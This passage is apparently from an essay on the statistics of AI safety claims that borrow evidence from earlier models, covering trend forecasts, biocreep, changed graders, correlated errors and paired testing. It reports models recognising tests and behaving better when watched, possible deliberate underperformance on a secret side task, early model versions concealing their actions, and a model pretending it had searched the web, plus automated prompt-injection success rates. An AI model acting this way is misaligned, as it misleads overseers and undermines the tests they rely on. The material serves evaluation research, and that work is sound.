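There is good evidence for such trends. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured the length of software tasks by how long they take people. The length of task that the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a few underlying dimensions of ability account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks could predict how well it would do on agent tasks,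 which require a series of actions. Abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly often followed a smooth curve that was already visible in the results of smaller models.

Using a trend comes at a statistical price, because the developer has to estimate its slope as well as its level. For the MAP prior, the variance of the prediction from k earlier models was τ²(1 + 1/k). With a straight-line trend, it becomes

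τ² × (1 + 1/k + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where t is the new model's position in the series, tᵢ are the positions of the earlier models, t̄ is their average and τ is now the spread around the line. For five equally spaced models and the next one in the series, the factor rises from 1.2 to 2.1. In the earlier example, with a failure rate of 5% and a spread of 2 points, the most that five models could be worth falls from 99 tests to 57. For a prediction two releases ahead, it falls to 42. A trend therefore removes the bias only by making the borrowed evidence worth less, and these figures assume that the straight line is correct.

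AISI's own forecasts show how uncertain the line can be. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes two of the institute's estimates of the doubling time for the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can reliably complete. The estimate was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. If models could manage one-hour tasks and the danger began at eight-hour tasks, the first estimate would leave two years before models reached the limit, and the second about 14 months.

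The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon exceeded the faster trend substantially as well, and that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The AI Security Institute measured how many months open-weight models lag behind the frontier, but cautions that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

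These findings are compatible with the evidence for smooth trends, because averages over many tasks and models can rise steadily while success on one task stays at zero for years and then reaches 100% within a single release. A developer can use forecasts of general progress to predict that an old claim of inability will expire, and roughly when to test again. But a claim that a specific new model can't do a specific dangerous thing needs a much more precise prediction than past trends have provided. Anthropic's decision to give its continuity argument less weight after a larger jump in capability is sensible for the same reason.

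### Drift that accumulates

Drift that is too small to matter between one source model and one new model can become large over several releases if each new model becomes the source for the next.

Non-inferiority trials aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. They can lead to what medical statisticians call biocreep, which D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003) describe in *Non-inferiority trials*. A slightly worse treatment passes and becomes the standard for the next trial, in which another slightly worse one passes. After enough trials, the accepted treatment may be no better than a placebo.

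Suppose a developer's first model has a failure rate of 2%, and it accepts each new model if the rate is at most 1 percentage point higher than the last. After five releases, the rate could be 7%:

| Model | Failure rate | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | – | – |
| Release 1 | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Release 2 | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
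| Release 3 | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Release 4 | 6% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Release 5 | 7% | 1 point | 5 points |

Every release met the rule, although the last model fails three and a half times as often as the first. If the developer runs 300 tests on each model and tests for an increase between consecutive models at the 5% significance level, it has only about a 13% to 20% chance of detecting each step. Comparing the fifth release directly with the first model would reveal the overall increase about 91% of the time.

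Changes in a consistent direction are most damaging when they accumulate over several releases. If each release changed the failure rate by about 1 percentage point, up or down at random, the total change after five releases would typically be about 2.2 points, because many of the changes would cancel. If all five changes went in the same direction, the total would be about 5 points.

A developer can have understandable reasons to accept small changes for the worse. With safeguards on, more prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.8 in coding. Anthropic called this a slight regression but thought the new model offered a better balance overall because it less often mistook harmless content for an attack. One such trade may well be right, but a series of them, each judged against the previous model, could leave users with much weaker protection than anyone would have accepted in a single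 step.

*Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of medical trials and found that biocreep was rare. One reason is that these trials apply the margin in the same way as the strict reading of the EU rule. With a 5% error rate, a treatment that is worse by exactly the margin has a one in twenty chance of passing, and the chance of five such treatments passing in a row is about one in three million.

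An AI developer could apply the same standard, but would need far more tests. With a failure rate of 2% and a margin of 1 percentage point, the developer would need roughly 2,400 tests of each model to have an 80% chance of passing a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one. A developer who only checks that the observed failure rate has not risen significantly is using the loose version of the rule, which usually passes models that are 1 point worse.

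Everson-Stewart and Emerson also found that biocreep was no longer rare when the existing treatment had become less effective than it was in its own earlier trials. The constancy assumption is the belief that the treatment's effect has not changed since those trials. It fails for antibiotics when bacteria become resistant.

AI models have a similar problem because attackers improve while a model stays the same. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan at first found no successful injections against the latest Claude models. Gray Swan and Anthropic then trained a stronger version on attacks against older models. Given 200 attempts, this version succeeded in more than half of the scenarios against both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A successor that matched either model's original result would have been "no worse" than a model whose protection had already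 failed.

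## Tests that are not comparable and sources that are not independent

When Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 looked much weaker than before, although neither model had changed. Any change in testing can shift scores, so two models that were tested differently may not be equally safe even if their scores match. Earlier models can also be so alike that several provide little more evidence than one.

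### Changed tests, graders and prompts

Google DeepMind warns in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that the results of its automated safety tests are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards, because it keeps refining the tests and updating their questions. It repeats the warning six months later in the card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

Both cards report the change from a predecessor instead of a failure rate. Gemini 3.7 Flash did 1.17 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash on text safety. The comparison is fair if Google ran both models on the new tests, as the card implies. But outsiders can't add up the changes from successive cards to see how far safety has drifted, because each card uses a different version of the tests.

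A new grader can matter as much as new questions. Suppose a model truly fails θ of the time, and an automated grader catches a share s of the failures but also wrongly flags a share f of the acceptable answers. The reported failure rate is

sθ + f(1 − θ)

If a model fails 2% of the time and the grader catches 90% of failures but also flags 3% of acceptable answers, the reported failure rate is 4.7%. If the developer improves the grader so that it flags only 0.5% of acceptable answers, the same model's reported rate falls to 2.3%. A successor that fails twice as often, 4% of the time, would score 4.1% with the new grader and look safer than its predecessor did with the old one.

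Scores also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. In Google's cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse in its Deep Think mode than without it, once the testers accounted for computing costs. If weak elicitation kept an old model's score low, a developer who borrows that score will underestimate the new model too. In one test of whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a secret side task, Anthropic optimised its prompts but did not fine-tune the model for the task, so it could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

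Test questions can also leak into the training data. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and would solve a share p of the rest, it scores c + (1 − c)p. With a fifth of the questions leaked, a model that would otherwise score 60% scores 68%. The inflated score overstates the risk if the test measures dangerous capability, but makes the new model look safer than it is if the test measures good behaviour.

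Anthropic searches for marker strings to keep public alignment tests out of its training data, and it does not train directly on its own audits. But it changes its training in response to problems found in the audits, and it acknowledges that repeated adjustments could have an effect similar to test material leaking into the training data. To reduce that risk for Mythos Preview, it designed the new training tasks to differ from its tests. The tests had also missed a good deal, and the most worrying behaviour in early versions of the model appeared when Anthropic's staff used those versions for complex work.

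### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when models do so well that it can no longer distinguish between them. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in capability. Matching scores on such a test would make borrowing look safer than it is, as with the two Astra models on AISI's network.

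Saturation can also force a developer to switch to a different kind of evidence. In February, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests were saturated by then, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Their opinions may well be informative, but a developer cannot pool them with an earlier model's success rate on a set of tasks.

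### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it usually recognized tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

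Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a similar task with 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest one did best:

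| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Anthropic's oldest model in the study was the small Haiku 4.5 and its newest was the large Opus 4.6, so part of that increase may be due to model size. The recognition scores are also not fully comparable. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model, rather than the best questions for each, could lower a score by up to 0.08, which is more than OpenAI's entire increase.

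Other studies disagree about how quickly recognition grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that recognition improved with size, following a power law. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Kumar and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models and found only weak growth, about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Training a model to follow instructions mattered more, adding 0.05 to 0.17. Some of the apparent recognition was sensitivity to format. On records that separated a message's format from its purpose, the best model scored only 0.62.

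### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters for safety claims only if it affects what the model does. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied 18.0% of the time with no introduction, 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The framing therefore affected compliance, but the results do not show that models simply behave better when they expect a test. The models were also fairly small, and most of the individual effects were not statistically significant.

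Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides more direct evidence. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, it voiced suspicions of being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. When Anthropic suppressed some of the internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. This suggests that the suspicion had been improving its behaviour, although suppressing the signals may have other effects too.

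*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind and reports that the effects vary in size and direction between models. It also cites evidence that models which learned about tests during training may act more safely without mentioning a test. Counting how often a model says it suspects a test can therefore miss the effect. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may think its actions have no consequences.

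*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside organisation that declined to issue an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model's outputs so often showed awareness of being tested.

Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in real use but only 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share q of the tests, its measured failure rate is

q × 1% + (1 − q) × 5%

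An old model that recognises 20% of its tests as tests fails 4.2% of them. A new model that behaves the same way but recognises 90% of the tests fails 1.4%. Even if the new model failed 8% of the time in real use, it would fail only 1.7% of the tests.

### Why matching scores are not enough

Changes in the test, the grader, the elicitation and the model's awareness all have the same statistical effect. Let θ be a model's true failure rate in real use, and let m be the difference between its expected test score and θ. The expected gap between the scores of two models is then

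(θ_new − θ_old) + (m_new − m_old)

The difference between two models' scores combines drift in the true failure rate, which matters for safety, with a change in measurement error. Borrowing methods use only the total, so if the true failure rate rises by 3 points while the measurement error falls by 3, the scores match. An adaptive method then detects no prior-data conflict and borrows heavily. Running more tests makes each score more precise but does not separate the two parts.

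If the measurement error is the same for both models, it cancels in a comparison. The tests can then support a claim that the new model is no worse than the old one, but not a claim that its failure rate is below 1%. In the extreme case where both models recognise every test, the scores show only how the models behave when they know they are being tested. The scores could be identical even if the failure rates in real use were very different.

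Records of real use avoid much of this problem, because models rarely mistake real conversations for tests. Williams and colleagues made two forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, in each of 20 categories. One reused the rates from the previous model, GPT-5.2, which amounts to borrowing at full weight. The other took real conversations with GPT-5.2, removed the model's last answer and had GPT-5.4 write a new one.

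The second method was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Carrying over the old rate therefore worked well where little had changed, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those are.

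Records from earlier models also can't include a rate for a new behaviour. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. The researchers concluded that their simulation would have revealed this behaviour before release. The simulation was much less reliable at predicting how often the behaviour would happen later. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2.

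### Counting sources that share mistakes

A developer with eight earlier models may have fewer than eight independent sources of evidence, because models can share a base model, training data or a teacher (a model whose outputs were used to train them). When they do, their results tend to be wrong in the same direction.

If k results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of m independent results has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the k results are worth:

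k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If n models have a pairwise correlation of r, they count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent sources. Eight models with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 8/6.6, or about 1.2, and adding more such models cannot raise the total above 1/r, or 1.25. The formula is exact for an average only when every source has the same variance, a condition stated in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026).

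Language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of 71 models that answered multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced 33% agreement. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models.

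Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They compared only models from different developers, so the trend does not simply reflect companies building new models from their old ones. If the trend continues, each new generation of models will provide fewer independent sources than the last.

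In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected for independent judges.

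Later measurements gave similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent judges. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using different developers' models reduced the correlation, but most of it remained. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that model family, prompt style and training seed did not simply explain the shared errors.

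These studies show that models often get the same questions wrong, but none of them measured dangerous behaviour. A borrowed safety claim depends on whether models share harmful tendencies, which could be more or less correlated than wrong answers. The 0.8 correlation in the example is only an illustration. Still, the results make it hard to defend treating each earlier model as an independent source without evidence that it is one.

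Developers often use one model to grade another, and shared mistakes affect these grades too. Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A developer who has an old model grade its successor may therefore get a favourable result partly because the two are related.

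### When shared descent helps and when it misleads

Related sources are poor evidence about AI models in general, but they can be excellent evidence about another member of the same family. Suppose failure rates are around 5% and vary between models with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Eight earlier models come from one family, and four-fifths of the variance comes from what the family has in common, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Even if the developer knows all eight failure rates exactly, there is a ceiling on how many new tests they can replace:

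| The eight sources | The new model | Most they can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to each other | Unrelated to them | 106 tests |
| One family | Has what the family shares | 528 tests |
| One family | Lacks what the family shares | 65 tests |

In the bottom row, the eight models together are worth barely more than a single model, which would be worth 59 tests. We can't tell from the source data which of the last two rows applies. In both cases the eight rates will typically differ by only about 0.9 points, so a MAP prior with a spread estimated from them will give them the weight of about 528 tests. If the new model lacks the shared trait, that is eight times what they are worth.

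The developer therefore has to know where the relevant trait comes from. Google built Gemini 3.7 Flash on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the new model card refers to the old one for architecture and training data. Knowledge that the older model acquired in its original training is likely to remain in the newer one, but behaviour that depends on the final stages of training is less likely to carry over, as OpenAI found when an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users.

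A shared flaw can also corrupt the evidence from a whole family of models. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, a technical error let the software that scored the model's work see the model's private reasoning. This could have taught the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Anthropic doesn't know how much effect the error had, but thinks it may have influenced the model's ability to keep secrets. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Early in its training, Mythos Preview also learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones.

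If several earlier models shared a flaw that made them better at hiding dangerous goals, that flaw would be a common cause of the clean records behind Anthropic's continuity argument. One more clean record from the same family would then do little to rule out the flaw.

### Which models and results become evidence

Long records of real use exist only for models that a developer considered fit for release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory models it does not intend to release, including Model 2. The record of its released models therefore reflects which models it chose to release as well as how it trained them.

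Suppose a fifth of the models that a developer trains have some dangerous trait, and its pre-release tests flag 80% of those and no harmless ones. If the developer releases the models that pass, 4.8% of them will have the trait. That is a fair estimate for a new model that has passed the same tests, but it is far too low for a model that staff are already using inside the company before testing is complete. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not know how risky Mythos Preview was when it first used the model internally.

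The developer can also count the same tests twice. If it uses 4.8% as the prior for a new model and then updates on the model passing the tests, the probability drops to 1.0%. But the 4.8% already accounts for passing, so the correct probability is still 4.8%.

Versions of a single model raise the same issue. In rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview actively concealed what they were doing. The final version's record does not include those cases, but they are evidence about what the training process can produce.

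Developers also choose which predecessor to cite. Google compared Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.6 Flash on content safety, but with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on stealth and situational awareness. Developers can have good reasons for such choices, but the freedom to choose allows the selection bias that the FDA's rules on choosing sources are meant to prevent. Suppose five earlier models each have a true failure rate of 2% and have each been tested 200 times. If the developer cites only the model with the fewest failures, its observed failure rate will average about 0.9%.

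The same bias can enter when developers decide which results to question. Google's staff reviewed material that the automated tests had flagged and reported that the losses in safety were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. This check is sensible, but the cards do not describe a similar search for failures that the tests had missed. Finding such failures could erase an apparent improvement in safety.

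Anthropic was more explicit about its choice of source in its *2025 pilot risk report*. It based the argument on Claude Opus 4 because it had studied that model especially closely, and it set out the conditions under which the report would also cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Studying a model closely doesn't make it representative, but readers could at least see which model the evidence came from and which later models Anthropic had decided it didn't cover.

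## How to build a safety claim that allows for failed exchangeability

AI developers can usually run an old model again on the same tests as the new one, whereas medical researchers who doubt that past patients were like the new ones cannot treat those patients again. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a language model can answer the same question any number of times, but nobody can undo a medical treatment to get another independent result. A developer who borrows evidence from an old model can therefore measure some of the differences between the two models instead of assuming them away.

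### Testing the old model again

In a paired test, the developer runs both models on the same tasks, with the same instructions, tools and grader, and compares the results task by task. If x and y are the two models' scores on a task, the average difference over n tasks has variance

(Var(x) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(x, y)) / n

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the covariance, Cov(x, y), is positive when both models tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. Wang gives the example of a 164-question coding benchmark on which a model gets half the answers right. Without pairing, two models' scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

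Pairing also reduces the number of tests needed to show non-inferiority. With a failure rate of 2%, a developer needs about 2,400 tests of each model without pairing to show that the new one is at most 1 percentage point worse. If half of each model's failures are on tasks that the other model also fails, about 1,240 paired tests are enough.

Re-testing the old model removes errors that come from changes in the test. In the earlier example of an improved grader, the successor looked safer only because its predecessor's score came from the old grader. Running the old model again with the improved grader would show this. A developer can also run an old model against the latest automated attacker instead of relying on its record against a weaker one.

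The average difference can hide changes that matter for safety. Two models might each fail 20 of 1,000 tasks but share only 5 of those failures. The new model then fails 15 tasks that the old one passed, and the developer should examine each of them. A developer who compares the new model with several old ones is also more likely to find a favourable result by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026) addresses this in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* by fitting one statistical model to all the AI models and their shared questions, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

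A finding of no difference means little unless the developer knows how small a difference the test could detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) first compares a model with itself, so that any gap between the two sets of answers must be noise. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it harmful, to see how much drift the test would pick up. With a few hundred answers per model, the test could reliably detect drifts of 3 to 11 percentage points. Rare failures need far more data. For example, telling a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

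Kaplan also found that a change in behaviour can disappear under one setting and reappear under another. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on advice that was 75% harmful, then asked questions about gaining resources or power for itself. When it reasoned before answering, its rate of acceptable answers was within 3 percentage points of the rate for a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. A paired test with reasoning switched on would have supported a claim that little had changed, but users who switched reasoning off to save money would have had a much worse model.

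Pairing does not remove errors that differ between the models. The grader may favour the model that resembles it more, and leaked questions still inflate the new model's score if only its training data contained them. Test recognition is the most serious of these errors. If the new model recognises more of the tests than the old one, it can look safer while behaving worse in real use, and running both models side by side would give the same misleading result.

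### How much borrowing the claim depends on

If the developer still needs the old results, it can report how strongly the claim depends on them. In a tipping-point analysis, researchers vary a doubtful assumption until the conclusion changes, then judge whether the assumption is believable at that point.

Suppose a new model has no failures in 200 tests and the developer wants 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Starting from a flat prior, the posterior is Beta(1, 201), and the probability of a rate below 1% is

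1 − 0.99^201 = 86.7%

The source model has 1,000 tests without a failure. If each counts as a fraction a of a new test, the probability becomes 1 − 0.99^(201 + 1,000a). It reaches 95% once the source adds the equivalent of 98 tests (97 would leave it at 94.996%), so the discount has to be at least about 0.098. The tipping point rises quickly if the new model fails:

| Failures in 200 new tests | Probability of a rate below 1%, without borrowing | Source tests needed | Discount needed |
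|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 98 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 59.8% | 272 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 32.6% | 427 | 0.427 |

Even a discount of 0.098 assumes that the two models are very similar. Under the formula that links the power prior to the MAP prior, it corresponds to a spread τ of roughly 0.7 percentage points at failure rates near 1%, so two successive models would typically differ by about 1 point. The success rates of prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differed by much more, 4.7 points in coding and 6.6 in computer use.

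The developer could instead run 98 more tests on the new model. If it passes them all, the posterior probability is the same as with 98 borrowed tests, but the chance of a false safety claim is much lower:

| True failure rate | Passes with 200 tests and 98 borrowed | Passes with 298 new tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 74% |
| 1% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| 1.5% | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Borrowing gains 8 points of power here but nearly triples the rate of false claims at the limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a false claim would be. By Calderazzo and colleagues' interpretation, a decision threshold reflects how bad one error is relative to the other, and the 95% standard treats a false safety claim as 19 times as bad as holding back a safe model. Someone who gives the source model no weight would see a 13.3% chance that the new model exceeds the limit, and should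 accept the claim only if a false one is at most about 6.5 times as bad as holding back a safe model.

The developer could also make a weaker claim that doesn't rely on data from the old model. The 200 clean tests alone give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1.5%, so in this example borrowing only lowers the limit from 1.5% to 1%.

### When the old record is too optimistic a prior

The old model's estimated failure rate, with all its uncertainty, can be too optimistic a prior for the new model, even when the developer is certain that the new model is no worse than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves this in a study of replacements for critical software, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency.

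Suppose the old system fails either 0.1% or 2% of the time, with equal probability. A developer who gives the new system the same two possibilities as its prior expects a failure rate of 1.05% before testing. Now suppose the new system is actually better in the bad case and fails 0.7% of the time instead of 2%. Both versions then pass 200 tests without a failure:

| | New system has the old one's rates | New system is better in the bad case |
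|---|---|---|
| Possible failure rates | 0.1% or 2% | 0.1% or 0.7% |
| Expected rate before testing | 1.05% | 0.40% |
| Chance of passing 200 tests in the bad case | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Probability of the bad case after passing | 2.1% | 23.1% |
| Expected rate after passing | 0.14% | 0.24% |

The improved system looks worse after the same clean tests because its faults are harder to detect. Passing 200 tests nearly rules out a 2% failure rate, because a system that failed that often would almost certainly have failed at least one of them. But a system with a 0.7% failure rate passes all 200 about a quarter of the time. If the safety limit were 0.5%, the developer who reused the old system's distribution would be 97.9% confident that the improved system was within it, when the right figure is 76.9%.

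Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by having the assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a distribution for the old system's failure rate and a confidence c that the new system is no worse. The method then searches all joint priors consistent with those beliefs and reports the one that makes the new system look worst after its tests.

In one of the paper's examples, the old system is expected to fail about once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case expected failure rate is 26.3 per million. Using the old system's distribution as the prior would give 8.9 per million, about a third as much.

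The results become much less favourable when the assessor is not certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. However many clean tests the new system passes, its worst-case expected failure rate can't fall below a floor set by the old system. With 90% confidence that the new system is no worse, the floor is the failure rate that the old system has only a 10% chance of being below. In a similar example with an old system that fails about once in 1,000 demands, the floor is 0.011% with 90% confidence and 0.069% with 50% confidence.

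For AI, 50% may be more accurate. In the comparison of nine product families described earlier, misbehaviour fell in five and rose in four. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor could use 50% as a conservative figure after a bug fix, because fixes help more often than they harm. A new AI model usually changes much more than a bug fix does, so an assessor would need evidence even for 50%.

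Assessors of conventional software can get below the floor if they have some reason to believe the old system has no faults. In another example, a 50% chance that the old system is fault-free reduces the worst-case expected failure rate after 10,000 failure-free tests from 0.1% to 0.0037%. Few people would give a large language model a serious chance of never failing, so AI developers cannot credibly use this argument.

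The floor makes conservative inference too pessimistic to be the main method for most AI claims, so it is more useful as a check. Littlewood and colleagues recommend taking a more optimistic method's answer and working out how confident the developer would need to be that the new system is no worse to get the same answer from conservative inference. If that requires 99% confidence, the developer should be able to explain where the confidence comes from. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends conservative inference to test results that may not be independent, a problem that also affects AI.

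The same mathematics applies when a system stays the same and its surroundings change. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that conditions in the new rocket would be no more demanding. A developer who gives an unchanged model new tools or more freedom to act makes a similar assumption.

### Hierarchical models and the capability trend

A developer with results from many AI models and tests can estimate how much the models differ instead of choosing one discount for all of them. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents a framework for this. It uses a hierarchical statistical model, which groups results into levels, such as questions within subjects and subjects within AI models. Each estimate moves part of the way towards its group's average, as in Bernardo's derivation.

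Grouping test questions by subject keeps large test sets from outweighing small ones. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Averaging all the answers gives 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is about halfway between the two subject scores. In a safety test, grouping could keep thousands of easy prompts from hiding failures in a small but dangerous category.

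The framework also accounts for repeated runs of the same task. Luettgau and colleagues tested four models on 165 multi-step tasks and found that on most tasks a model either always succeeded or always failed. Ten runs of such a task provide little more evidence than one. In Kaplan's tests, asking the same question in different words increased the variance of a comparison by a factor of up to three. If the 200 tests in the tipping-point example provided only as much evidence as 67 independent ones, the probability without borrowing would drop from 87% to 50%, and the developer would have to borrow the equivalent of 231 tests instead of 98.

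A hierarchical model can include known differences between AI models. If capability is one of them, the log-odds of success for model j on a dangerous task are

α + β × capabilityⱼ + uⱼ

where β is the slope of the trend and uⱼ is how far the model lies above or below it. These deviations may be exchangeable even though the success rates are not. A simplified example uses percentages and equally spaced releases:

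| Release | Success rate | Distance from the average (points) | Distance from the trend line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | −7.0 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 13% | −5.0 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 19% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 21% | +3.0 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 26% | +8.0 | +0.4 |

The distances from the average are enough to put the releases in the right order, so the labels are informative, but the distances from the trend line don't reveal the order. Including the trend also raises the predicted success rate for a sixth model from 18% to 29%, and lowers the developer's confidence that the rate is below 25% from about 82% to below 4%.

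HiBayES proposes this kind of borrowing as future work but does not demonstrate it. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that evaluators could store results from earlier tests as priors and use one model to predict another from the same developer. Some of their default choices would need to change first. In an example that compares two models, the prior for the spread between them implies that their odds of success typically differ by only about 10%. With hundreds of answers per test, the data overrode the prior, so it did no harm. With only 20 safety tests of a new model, the same prior would amount to assuming that the new model is almost the same as the old one.

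Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also unsuitable for safety claims. Two models count as equivalent when the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely within the wider one. An old model with 20 failures in 1,000 tests would have an interval of about 1% to 3%, and a new model with 1 failure in 20 tests would have one of about 0.3% to 21%. They would count as equivalent even though the new model's failure rate could be several times higher. A developer should instead set a margin in advance and show that the difference in failure rates lies within it.

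Modelling the trend cannot correct for differences that the test doesn't measure. If failure rates fall only because newer models recognise more often that they are being tested, the trend line will predict further improvement that isn't real. The trend also can't predict a jump from a series of zeros, such as the one on the AI Security Institute's hardest network. When every earlier model has scored zero, many different slopes fit the data, so the prior largely determines the forecast.

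### Costly tests and rare harms

One objection is that new tests are expensive, which is why developers want to borrow evidence. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task can use hundreds of dollars of computing. At $168 per run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on the institute's hardest network, 98 more tests would cost about $16,500. That is a small expense for a company releasing a leading model, but it could be a serious one for a small developer, especially if it also has to re-test the old model.

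Cost is a good reason to borrow, but it does not make the borrowed evidence more relevant. A developer who can't afford more tests can still publish the 87% result or claim a limit of 1.5%. The case for borrowing is stronger when tests need people who are scarce, such as weapons experts, because a developer can't quickly find more of them, even with more money. AI developers are then in much the same position as researchers who study rare diseases.

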